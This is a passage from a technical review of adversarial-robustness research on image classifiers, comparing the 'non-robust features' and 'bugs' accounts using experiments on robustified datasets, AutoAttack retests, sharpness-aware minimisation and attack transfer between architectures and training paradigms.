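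Apart from the relabelling results, the main support for this assumption is a test with data augmentation. The researchers had trained their CIFAR-10 network with random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes, so it should have learned features that survive them. They attacked test images with a large L-infinity budget of 16/255, then applied the same kinds of random changes to the attacked images. The network still assigned the target label to 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples, compared with 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method. It classified 85.7% of the Nakkiran examples correctly again.

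Nakkiran's method may exaggerate this contrast. If the perturbation also strengthens the evidence for the true class, the network is more likely to return to the right answer once the bug stops working. Small shifts can also change how networks classify unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* studied the unaltered ImageNet photographs that an adversarially trained network gets right and a standard one gets wrong. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group, but about as many others joined it, so its size barely changed.

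The researchers counted an attack as a bug if its score was below a cutoff, and reported results for several cutoffs. These are the figures for the loosest one, 0.10, on CIFAR-10:

| L-infinity budget | Standard network: robust accuracy | Standard network: share of bugs | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
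| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the standard network were bugs at very small budgets, but almost none were at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the share of bugs fell more slowly, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255. Adversarial training shifted this pattern to larger budgets. At 8/255, the budget used in that training, more than a third of the attacks that still succeeded on CIFAR-10 were bugs.

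Even the loosest cutoff is strict. If the ensemble is normally confident, and an attack moves its average prediction from 90% dog and 10% cat to 80% dog and 20% cat, the score is already about 0.12. An attack above the cutoff has therefore changed something that affects the other networks' predictions, but it may still succeed mostly because of a bug. The researchers expect bugs and features to lie on a continuous spectrum.

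The figures also cover only the adversarial examples that PGD finds, not all that exist. At 8/255, Nakkiran's method succeeded on 98.6% of images, while ordinary PGD produced almost no bugs. Part of the reason may be that PGD keeps making the image look more like the target for all 100 steps, even after the network is wrong. It may therefore add features to an image when a smaller, bug-based change had already been enough to fool the network. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change would probably find more bugs than the table shows.

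More seriously, all the reference networks share one design, so they may share flaws that come from the design rather than the data. The measure would count those flaws as features. In 2018, He and colleagues found signs of such flaws when they isolated the architecture-specific part of a perturbation. For GoogLeNet, this part fooled 44.8% of newly trained GoogLeNets but only 26.2% of networks with other designs. The share of true bugs could therefore be higher than the table shows, and an ensemble of mixed designs would be a better reference.

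### Flat minima and the loss of bugs

The distinction between bugs and features also bears on a dispute about sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM. SAM trains a network to withstand the worst small change to its weights, rather than to its input as in adversarial training, and developers use it mainly to improve standard accuracy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM also improves robustness. Against AutoAttack with a small L2 budget of about 0.125, accuracy rose from 3.4% with standard training to 25.4% with SAM, and standard accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training reached 57.5% against the same attack, but its standard accuracy was 64.2%.

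Zhang and colleagues concluded that SAM leads networks to learn more robust features. To support this, they used an artificial dataset from Tsipras and colleagues with one strong coordinate and many weak ones. They proved that SAM gives the strong coordinate more relative weight, but the effect is small. If ε is the size of the change to the weights, the relative weight grows by a factor of about 1 + (2/3)ε², an increase of less than 1% when ε is 0.1.

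The 2026 measurements suggest another explanation. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, SAM reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. If every error under attack counts as a successful attack, bugs fell from roughly 21% of all test images to 6%, while other successful attacks rose from about 12% to 15%. On SVHN, bugs almost disappeared at every budget tested.

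The researchers also measured how large a perturbation has to be before it alters the features that an ensemble of networks shares:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average L2 size | Average L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.38 | 0.013 |
| SAM | 0.38 | 0.013 |
| Adversarial | 1.61 | 0.051 |

SAM left these sizes unchanged, while adversarial training roughly quadrupled them. This is good evidence against Zhang and colleagues' explanation, at least for these networks. Their own result is consistent with this, since they saw the improvement at an L2 budget of 0.125, only a third of the average needed to alter shared features. The link to sharpness also makes sense, because when the researchers plotted the network's error around individual adversarial examples, the bugs lay in narrow pits, where a small random change to the image was enough to undo the attack. The error around feature-based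 examples was about as smooth as it was around ordinary photographs.

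## Datasets altered so that ordinary training gives some robustness

The relabelling experiments add non-robust features to images, and Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing them. If their hypothesis is right, standard training on the resulting images should produce a more robust network. On CIFAR-10 it did, but later tests with stronger attacks showed much less robustness than the first results suggested.

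### Rebuilding a photograph from what a robust network uses

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to filter out non-robust features, since nobody can list those features in a photograph and delete them. The network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, and the network scores each class with a weighted sum of them. In the 2019 framework, these numbers are the features the network uses. If adversarial training has worked, they should mostly be robust.

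To rebuild a picture of a dog, they took another training image at random, say a truck, and changed its pixels until the last hidden layer responded to it much as it responds to the dog. In symbols, they searched for the image *x*ᵣ that minimises

‖*g*(*x*ᵣ) − *g*(*x*)‖₂

where *x* is the picture of the dog and *g*(*x*) is the layer's list of numbers for it. Each of 1,000 gradient steps moved the image by 0.1 in the L2 norm. The total change had no limit, except that pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. The rebuilt picture then went into a new training set with the label "dog". Doing this for every training image gives the robustified dataset. The same procedure with a standard network as the filter gives the non-robust rebuilt dataset, which serves as a control.

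The starting image has to be random because a search that started from the dog picture itself would begin with a difference of zero and leave all the picture's non-robust features in place. A random starting image also has non-robust features, but it may show a truck, a frog or another dog. Across the whole dataset, these features have no connection with the new labels, so learning them doesn't help a network predict those labels. Ilyas and colleagues also tried starting from random noise, with 10,000 steps instead of 1,000.

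The method assumes that the search changes only the features it is meant to match and leaves all others unchanged from the starting image. This cannot be checked directly, because the other features are those the filter network does not use, and nobody has a list of them. The assumption could easily fail, because while the search is adding a dog's outline to the truck, it may also add a fine texture that predicts "dog" and that an attacker can reverse. The rebuilt image would then contain a non-robust feature paired with the correct label.

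The robustified images look like their targets, so a person would mostly agree with the labels. Images in the control dataset look more like their starting images, as one would expect if small pixel changes can greatly alter a standard network's last hidden layer.

### The 2019 results

Ilyas and colleagues tested all the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Only the second row of the table used adversarial training:

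| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, on robustified dataset (from images) | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on robustified dataset (from noise) | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, on non-robust rebuilt dataset (from images) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

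Training on robustified images lowered standard accuracy by about ten points and raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to about 48% at the smaller perturbation budget. The control produced almost no robustness, so rebuilding images does not by itself make a network robust. Networks whose architectures differed from the filter's gave the same results, which is evidence that the images do not merely encode the filter's weights. Starting the search from noise gave better robustness at the larger budget, but that search also ran ten times as long, so either difference could be the cause.

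The control network's standard accuracy of 87.68% is some evidence that non-robust features are useful, but it is weaker evidence than the shifted-label result. Robust features can leak into the control images, as they can with random labels, and this time no budget limited the leakage. The accuracy also depended on the starting point, falling to 45.60% when the control images started from noise, perhaps because those images were too unlike photographs.

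Even in the 2019 results, training on the robustified dataset gave much less robustness than adversarial training. To find out where the robustness was lost, Ilyas and colleagues attacked one of the networks with an L2 budget of 0.25. Under attack, it correctly classified 77.33% of the robustified images it had trained on, 62.49% of robustified test images and 48.27% of ordinary test images. The last figure matches the network whose images started from noise. About half of the 29-point drop therefore comes from testing on new images, and half from testing on real photographs instead of robustified ones.

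They also checked whether the networks only seemed robust because the attack was weak. They ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, then 1,000 steps of an attack with a different loss, which compares the true class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes. Accuracy never fell by more than two points. But both attacks follow the network's gradient, so they can fail on a network that isn't robust if its gradients are uninformative.

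### Retests with AutoAttack

AutoAttack is harder to fool because it combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients at all. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, used it to test four kinds of network on a new robustified version of CIFAR-10, made with a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training with an L-infinity budget. These are their results at 8/255:

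| Network | Standard accuracy | 20 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% |

The robustified dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had released did little better, with at most 1.19% under the same attack.

Tsilivis and colleagues traced the false robustness to overconfidence. During training, the small convolutional network's confidence in its answer approached 100% for nearly every test image. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. When a network is highly confident in the right answer, this loss is close to zero and barely changes when the pixels change, so PGD has no useful direction to follow, even if a nearby image would fool the network. On misclassified images, the loss and its gradient grew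 during training. With adversarial training, by contrast, the loss fell on both correctly classified and misclassified images.

The results of AutoAttack's separate attacks support this explanation. The small network trained on the released dataset classified 65.25% of unaltered test images correctly, and 60.02% under the cross-entropy attack at 8/255. Another attack removes the effect of overconfidence by using a loss that stays the same when all the network's scores grow in proportion, and it reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Accuracy was 0.07% under the attack that doesn't use gradients.

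A year later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported a less extreme result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained a ResNet-18 on a robustified dataset and measured 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. PGD with 1,000 steps gave 14.35%, overstating the robustness by only about two points.

Li and colleagues pointed out that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, which is unusual for CIFAR-10. They then varied the augmentation while keeping the other settings fixed:

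| Augmentation | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack, L2 budget 0.5 | AutoAttack, L-infinity budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Augmentation changed standard accuracy by only a few points but more than doubled robust accuracy, and random crops alone produced most of the gain. One plausible reason is that it is harder to train a network to high confidence on all its training images when exactly the same image never appears twice.

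The two groups' measurements largely agree under matching conditions. On the released dataset, at the same two budgets, Tsilivis and colleagues measured 0.2% to 6.9% in L2 and 0.05% to 4.65% in L-infinity, depending on the network. Li and colleagues' figures without augmentation, 8.24% and 4.27%, are close to the top of those ranges. The headline results differ more, partly because one group used a budget of 8/255 and the other used 4/255.

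Other training choices may also have contributed. Tsilivis and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 50 for Li and colleagues, and they chose the learning rate by accuracy under gradient-based attacks. That criterion favours any network against which such attacks are ineffective, including one whose gradients have vanished, so it probably selected for the failure they later found. The failure is still real and a good reason not to rely on PGD alone, but training on robustified images does not inevitably cause it.

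The original L2 result holds up better than the near-zero figures suggest. Ilyas and colleagues trained with augmentation on a dataset built using images as starting points, and reported 21.85% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Li and colleagues also used augmentation and got 19% to 21% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The networks differ, so the comparison is approximate, but AutoAttack does not seem to remove most of the effect at that budget. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 is a far harder test because it allows much larger changes.

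### Robustness in networks that learn without labels

Li and colleagues also trained networks on robustified images with self-supervised methods, which do not use class labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's output and attacked the network and classifier together using AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 4/255. When the robustified images came from a supervised robust network, robust accuracy was 0.23% for contrastive learning and 2.73% for masked image modelling.

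They conclude that robust features extracted in this way cannot make a network robust in general, and that vulnerability may come from models as well as data. But the contrast with supervised learning is smaller than it looks, because a supervised network scored only 3.52% in the same comparison, far below the 12.37% in their other test. The dataset therefore gave little robustness even under supervised training, so the self-supervised networks' low scores are weak evidence about how much robustness a better robustified dataset could give.

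### How non-robust features come back

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment in 2026 with L-infinity budgets and 100 steps of PGD:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 3/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, on robustified dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
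| Standard, on non-robust rebuilt dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Training on robustified images greatly improved robust accuracy at 3/255, but robust accuracy fell to 9.3% at 5/255 and was no higher than with the control dataset at 8/255. AutoAttack would probably give lower figures. But since ordinary PGD already broke this network at 8/255, vanishing gradients cannot be the main reason that robustified datasets fall short of adversarial training.

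The paper considers two other reasons. Robustified images might protect a network from attacks on non-robust features but not from attacks on bugs, or the network might have learned non-robust features again. If the first reason were correct, most successful attacks should be bugs. The researchers tested this by measuring how far an attack also shifts the predictions of four similarly trained networks. By the measure's loosest cutoff, only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs, which favours the second reason.

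They then used the network trained on robustified images as the filter for another round of rebuilding. If the network relied on robust features, the new images should have looked like their targets. Instead, they looked mostly like their starting images, as in the non-robust rebuilt dataset. This check is weaker evidence than the measurements because it relies on judging sample images by eye, but it suggests the same thing.

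The researchers explain this by proposing that robust features are partly built from useful non-robust ones. A search that copies a robust feature into an image also copies its fragile components, and nothing in standard training favors combining them in the robust way. If so, the assumption that Ilyas and colleagues could not check is false. The researchers therefore attribute the gap to "naive attempts" to put robust features into a dataset, and reject Li and colleagues' view that it reveals a further weakness that robust features don't protect against.

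Their case is strong for changes of 8/255 but weaker for smaller ones. At 3/255, 40.3% of successful attacks counted as bugs, so bugs probably explain part of the gap. The measure could also count fragile patterns introduced by the rebuilding as features of the data, even if they were absent from real photographs, which matters more here than in their other experiments. The four comparison networks probably trained on the same rebuilt images, and if so, they would all learn any such pattern.

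### Optimising a dataset for robustness directly

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried to make a robust dataset without first training a robust network. They used the neural tangent kernel to calculate how small changes to the training images would affect a very wide network's errors after training. In each round, they attacked a batch of other images, then adjusted the training images, and usually their labels, to reduce the errors on the attacked batch.

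A small convolutional network trained on 40,000 such images scored 67.03% on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network of the same design scored 31.49%. Under AutoAttack, the first network's score fell to 0.00% and the second's only to 26.18%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the corresponding AutoAttack scores were 0.00% and 88.77%. The gradients had vanished again, so using a robust network as a filter is not the only cause of this problem.

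More recent work has mostly tried to add robustness to dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) records how a network's weights change during adversarial training, then designs synthetic images so that standard training on them follows a similar path. Networks trained on these images gained some robustness without adversarial training of their own.

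Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, instead attack images while building the dataset and concentrate on those closest to being misclassified. They tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and L-infinity budgets. The table compares their method with D4M, which uses a diffusion model to generate representative images of each class and, as they describe it, has no specific mechanism for robustness:

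| Method and images per class | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues, 1 | 35.04% | 21.20% | 13.36% |
| D4M, 1 | 23.39% | 7.88% | 1.93% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues, 50 | 64.73% | 22.49% | 3.56% |
| D4M, 50 | 69.81% | 21.77% | 3.50% |

With one image per class, the robust method was clearly better, though neither network was accurate enough to be useful. With 50 images per class, the two were almost equally robust and D4M had higher standard accuracy.

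The fall in robustness at 4/255, from 13.36% to 3.56%, also fits a wider pattern. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that networks trained on very few synthetic images can be more robust than networks trained on the original data, but that robustness tends to decline as the number of images grows. The features hypothesis would roughly predict this if a few images can convey only the coarsest features of each class, though other explanations are possible. None of these methods gives nearly as much robustness as adversarial training on the full dataset.

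### What the robustified dataset establishes

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is "not necessarily tied to the standard training framework" and is also a property of the dataset. AutoAttack results support this conclusion for small perturbations. Changing the images while keeping the training procedure the same raised robust accuracy from about zero to about 19% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 12% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They also called the robustness "good", which does not hold at least for L-infinity changes of 8/255, where robust accuracy was 2% or less in every retest.

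The claim that robustified images contain mainly robust features is also in doubt. Without it, the experiment can't show that removing non-robust features made the networks more robust. The doubt also means that the poor results at 8/255 do not refute the hypothesis, since no one has yet trained a network on images known to be free of non-robust features.

A further limit is that the robustness originally came from adversarial training. This training had taught the filter network which features withstand attack, and the rebuilt images carried that information. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this is a form of distillation, but say their aim was to transfer robustness by changing only the training images. Their result shows that the choice of images matters, but not that anyone could have found the robust features from the original photographs alone. The kernel method and the basic form of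 the 2026 method need no robust network at the start, but both still use attacks to decide how to change the images.

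## Whether different models rely on the same non-robust features

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another that has a different architecture or was trained on different images. This effect, called transfer, lets an attacker build an attack on a substitute network and use it against a system whose inner workings are secret. Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer by arguing that non-robust features are properties of the data. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features misleads all the networks that use it the same way.

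Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, cite earlier attacks that transferred between neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees, which suggests that shared quirks of design are not enough to explain transfer. They also cite attacks that transferred between networks trained on different kinds of image, such as cartoons and paintings. Those networks did not share a data distribution, so the features account explains these attacks only if very different collections of images have some non-robust features in common.

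### Five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation with the shifted-label dataset, whose perturbations came from a standard ResNet-50. They trained five architectures on it and measured their accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled standard networks with the same architectures. If transfer comes from shared features, the ResNet-50's attacks should more often fool the architectures that learn more from its perturbations. The results followed this pattern.

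Nakkiran suggested a targeted version, in which a transferred attack counts only if the second network predicts the class the attacker chose. The pattern also held in this version. The targeted version is more informative because a very fragile network might misclassify almost any perturbed input, but fragility alone would not lead it to predict the attacker's class.

A correlation over five architectures is weak evidence. With five points, a correlation coefficient has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even an observed value of 0.95 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to nearly 1.

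Testing more architectures would narrow that range but not rule out the other explanations. An architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 may share both its features and its quirks. It could then learn from the relabelled images because of the shared features, even if the attacks transfer to it because of the shared quirks. He and colleagues found in 2018 that part of a perturbation can be specific to one architecture, so this possibility is realistic.

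Architectures may also differ in how readily they learn fragile patterns of any kind. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021) studied batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over each batch of images. Adding it to a ResNet-50 raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.15% to 95.60% and lowered robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25 from 29.24% to 9.15%. Networks without it also struggled to learn from datasets in which only non-robust features predict the label. Batch normalisation could therefore make an architecture better at learning from relabelled images and easier to fool. In that case the correlation would reflect how much each architecture relies on non-robust features in general, rather than how closely its features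 match the ResNet-50's.

Nakkiran's experiment is better evidence than comparisons between architectures, because he directly varied whether perturbations made for one network fool others. When he designed perturbations not to fool other networks, new networks trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary images.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

The features account also predicts which wrong answer the second network will give. If an attack adds a frog pattern to a picture of a cat, every network that uses the pattern should classify the picture as a frog. Waseda and colleagues tested this by recording whether, when an attack was transferred, the second network was still right, made the same mistake as the first, or made a different mistake. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes), and counted only images that both networks classified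 correctly before the attack and the first network misclassified after it.

When two networks both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class most of the time. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong classes, they would have agreed about one time in nine. Shared mistakes were more common when the networks had similar decision boundaries.

Different mistakes were still common enough to need an explanation. On STL-10, one-step targeted attacks produced different mistakes about 20% of the time, even between two networks with the same architecture and the same random initial weights. Different mistakes also occurred between a network and an earlier version of itself from the same training run. Larger perturbations caused more same mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

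Waseda and colleagues proposed that one perturbation can contain patterns from two classes. A perturbed cat might contain both dog and frog patterns, and a network that gives more weight to the dog patterns will answer "dog" while another answers "frog". To test this, they built an attack that pushes one network towards one random class and a second network towards another, using a single perturbation. It succeeded on more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then labelled the perturbed images with either the first network's target or the second's, trained new networks on each version, and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

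| Networks attacked | Labels in the new training set | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's target | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's target | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | First network's target | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Second network's target | 59.2% | 58.9% |

Seven of the eight results are far above the 10% expected from guessing. The eighth is only 10.2%, but Waseda and colleagues count it as a success. It may come from a failed training run, because a new ResNet-18 reached 53.7% in the corresponding test on STL-10.

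A new network can therefore learn about either class from the same pixels, depending on the label. The two targets were drawn independently at random, so learning one could not help with the other. But some of this accuracy may come from robust features, because random labels let traces of them leak in and the L2 budget of 1.0 was twice the original. The attack was also designed to cause different mistakes, which ordinary attacks may cause in another way. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether non-robust features explain all mistakes of either kind.

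They then checked whether patterns that several networks use produce more agreement. When they made targeted attacks with a ResNet-18 alone, 676 of 5,000 attacks fooled both it and a VGG-16, and the two networks gave the same wrong class in 63% of those cases. When they attacked a DenseNet-121 at the same time, the number rose to 1,058 and the agreement to 80%. The joint attack failed against the ResNet-18 on 1,988 images, up from 414. They attribute this increase to the joint attack being unable to rely on patterns that only the ResNet-18 used. It may also have happened because the attack took only ten steps, and fooling two networks in that many steps is harder than fooling one.

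Two networks can agree on the wrong class without sharing features. Waseda and colleagues also attacked networks that sort photographs of aircraft into 100 variants. Untargeted attacks often produced the same mistake in both networks. The researchers took this as a sign of non-robust features, but a Boeing 737-700 may look most like one other variant, and then almost any disturbance would lead both networks to that answer. Targeted attacks avoid this problem because the attacker picks the class at random. Of the mistakes these attacks caused, 6% to 10% were the same in a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, still well above the 1% expected from random errors.

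### Usefulness across learning paradigms

All of these networks learned from class labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues argue that non-robust features look useful because of this training. They point out that if someone plants a meaningless pattern in the training images (a backdoor), a network can learn to associate it with a class. In their view, a feature is truly useful only if it helps under several learning paradigms, and they expect the features people use to meet this standard.

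They compared supervised learning with three paradigms that use no labels: contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion, which trains a network to remove added noise. Their definition treats a feature *g* as a filter that turns each image into another image, for example one that keeps only the edges. For a paradigm *T*, they train a network on the filtered images and then train a linear classifier on its output. The usefulness *U*(*g*, *T*) is the resulting accuracy on ordinary images. Since some paradigms give higher accuracy than others whatever the feature, they divide by the accuracy *U*(*T*) that the same paradigm reaches with unfiltered training images:

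relative usefulness = *U*(*g*, *T*) / *U*(*T*)

Cross-paradigm usefulness is the lowest of these ratios over the four paradigms. In practice there is no filter that isolates robust or non-robust features, so Li and colleagues used new versions of the robustified dataset and the non-robust rebuilt dataset. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. Li and colleagues reported these ratios:

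| Dataset and features | Masked | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Reported worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.134 |

The worst cases reported for Tiny-ImageNet don't match the values in their rows. The lowest ratios in those rows are 0.691 for robust features and 0.074 for non-robust ones, so the gap, as the paper defines it, is wider than reported.

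On CIFAR-10, non-robust features were slightly more useful than robust ones under supervised learning but much less useful under the other three training paradigms. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that help under one kind of training objective but are of little use under others.

Part of the disagreement with Ilyas and colleagues is about definitions. In the 2019 paper, a feature is useful if it correlates with the true label in the data, regardless of how a network learns. Li and colleagues also require that every paradigm they test can learn from the feature, so a single failure disqualifies it. The comparison with backdoors is also imperfect. Backdoor patterns don't appear in ordinary photographs and don't help classify them, whereas networks trained on non-robust features classify ordinary test images well above chance.

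### Whether the rebuilt images give a fair test

The gap may also come from how Li and colleagues built their datasets. They made each non-robust image by changing a random photograph by at most 0.5 in the L2 norm, so an image labelled "dog" may show a truck with a faint dog pattern added. They did not limit the changes to the robustified images, and one labelled "dog" usually looks like a dog.

Supervised training rewards learning the faint pattern, because the image is labelled "dog" and the visible truck doesn't help to predict that label. A contrastive network is trained without the label and only has to recognise that two altered copies come from the same picture, for which the truck is enough. Masked image modelling rewards learning the pattern even less, because predicting the perturbation perfectly would explain little more than 0.1% of the variation in a typical CIFAR-10 image. The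 total squared variation of such an image around the average is roughly 190 (3,072 values with a standard deviation of about 0.25), and the squared size of the perturbation is at most 0.25.

In the robustified images, by contrast, a network that learns only the visible content also learns what the label describes. The comparison therefore changes both whether the features are robust and whether the visible content matches the label. The self-supervised networks could have scored badly on the non-robust images even if they use the same fragile patterns when they learn from ordinary photographs. Training the final linear classifier on ordinary labelled photographs would have been a useful check, since a good score would suggest that the networks had learned the visible content of the rebuilt images.

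An experiment in the paper's appendix partly avoids this problem. Li and colleagues made non-robust datasets with self-supervised networks instead of supervised ones, and started from random noise, so that no visible object competed with the pattern. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images of networks trained on these datasets:

| Network that supplied the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
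|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

The top row is the paper's best evidence for features that belong to one paradigm. A new contrastive network reached 60.02%, while a supervised network reached only 18.71%, although supervised training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. When Li and colleagues started from photographs instead of noise, the figures were 41.80% and 22.18%. These results also weaken the objection about visible content, since a contrastive network can evidently learn a faint pattern despite an unrelated object in the photograph, at least when the pattern came from another contrastive network.

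The other two rows are less informative. Masked and diffusion networks learned little even from their own paradigm's features, so these features may contain little information about the classes. Images that start from noise are also very unlike photographs, which may be why Ilyas and colleagues' supervised network did poorly when trained on such images, even with *supervised* non-robust features. Some of the low scores in the supervised column may have the same cause.

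### Attacks between paradigms

Attack transfer can be tested without the rebuilt images, because both networks can learn from ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues attacked networks from each training paradigm, with a linear classifier on top, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other networks. The attacks transferred well among three supervised networks (a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3) but poorly between paradigms, even between supervised and contrastive networks that were both ResNets. Li and colleagues concluded that the paradigm affects transfer much more than the architecture does.

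They see further support in the contrast with ordinary performance. Self-supervised networks learn representations that work well for classifying ordinary images, so the paradigms evidently share much useful information. If attacks don't transfer between them, the attacks presumably exploit something other than that shared information.

But some of the failure comes from the attack itself. In another experiment, Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive objective and measured the effect on classification. With the full contrastive set-up, accuracy fell only from 78.51% to 70.31%. When they simplified the attack so that it only pushed the network's output for the altered image away from its output for the original, accuracy fell to 33.20%. Attacking the classification objective directly reduced it to 0.78%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between paradigms "is not absolute".

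The claim about architecture is also too broad, because the three supervised networks were all convolutional. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested transformers as well. They made targeted attacks with a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and varied how robust the ResNet-50 was. Two of the networks they tested the attacks on were ViT, a transformer that classifies images, and CLIP, a model that learned to match images with short descriptions. The table gives the share of images that each network put in the attacker's chosen class:

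| Network tested | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained, L2 budget 0.1 | Adversarially trained, L2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks from the standard ResNet-50 barely worked on CLIP, which fits Li and colleagues' finding. But they also barely worked on ViT, which learned to classify images from labels, as the ResNet-50 did. A large enough change of architecture seems to block transfer about as well as a change of training paradigm. Li and colleagues' comparison also changed both at once for the masked and diffusion networks, which were a transformer and a U-Net. Only the supervised and contrastive networks, both ResNets, differed in paradigm alone.

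The other columns show that networks can have something in common even when attacks transfer poorly from standard networks. When the source was a slightly robust ResNet-50, more than a quarter of the attacks made CLIP classify the image as the attacker's target class, out of 1,000 classes.

The patterns in these attacks were still non-robust to changes as large as the attack's. Changing every value of a typical ImageNet picture by 16/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 24, more than 200 times the training budget of 0.1, so a feature that withstands changes within the training budget can still be easy for the attack to reverse. Adversarial training on such a small budget removes only the most fragile patterns, and the improvement in transfer suggests that networks share these patterns least.

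Springer and colleagues propose that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every other network, while highly robust ones don't use many of the fragile features that standard networks use. This would explain why transfer to convolutional networks fell again when the source's training budget rose from 0.1 to 1. Transfer to adversarially trained networks, however, kept improving as the source became more robust, and attacks from the standard source didn't transfer to them.

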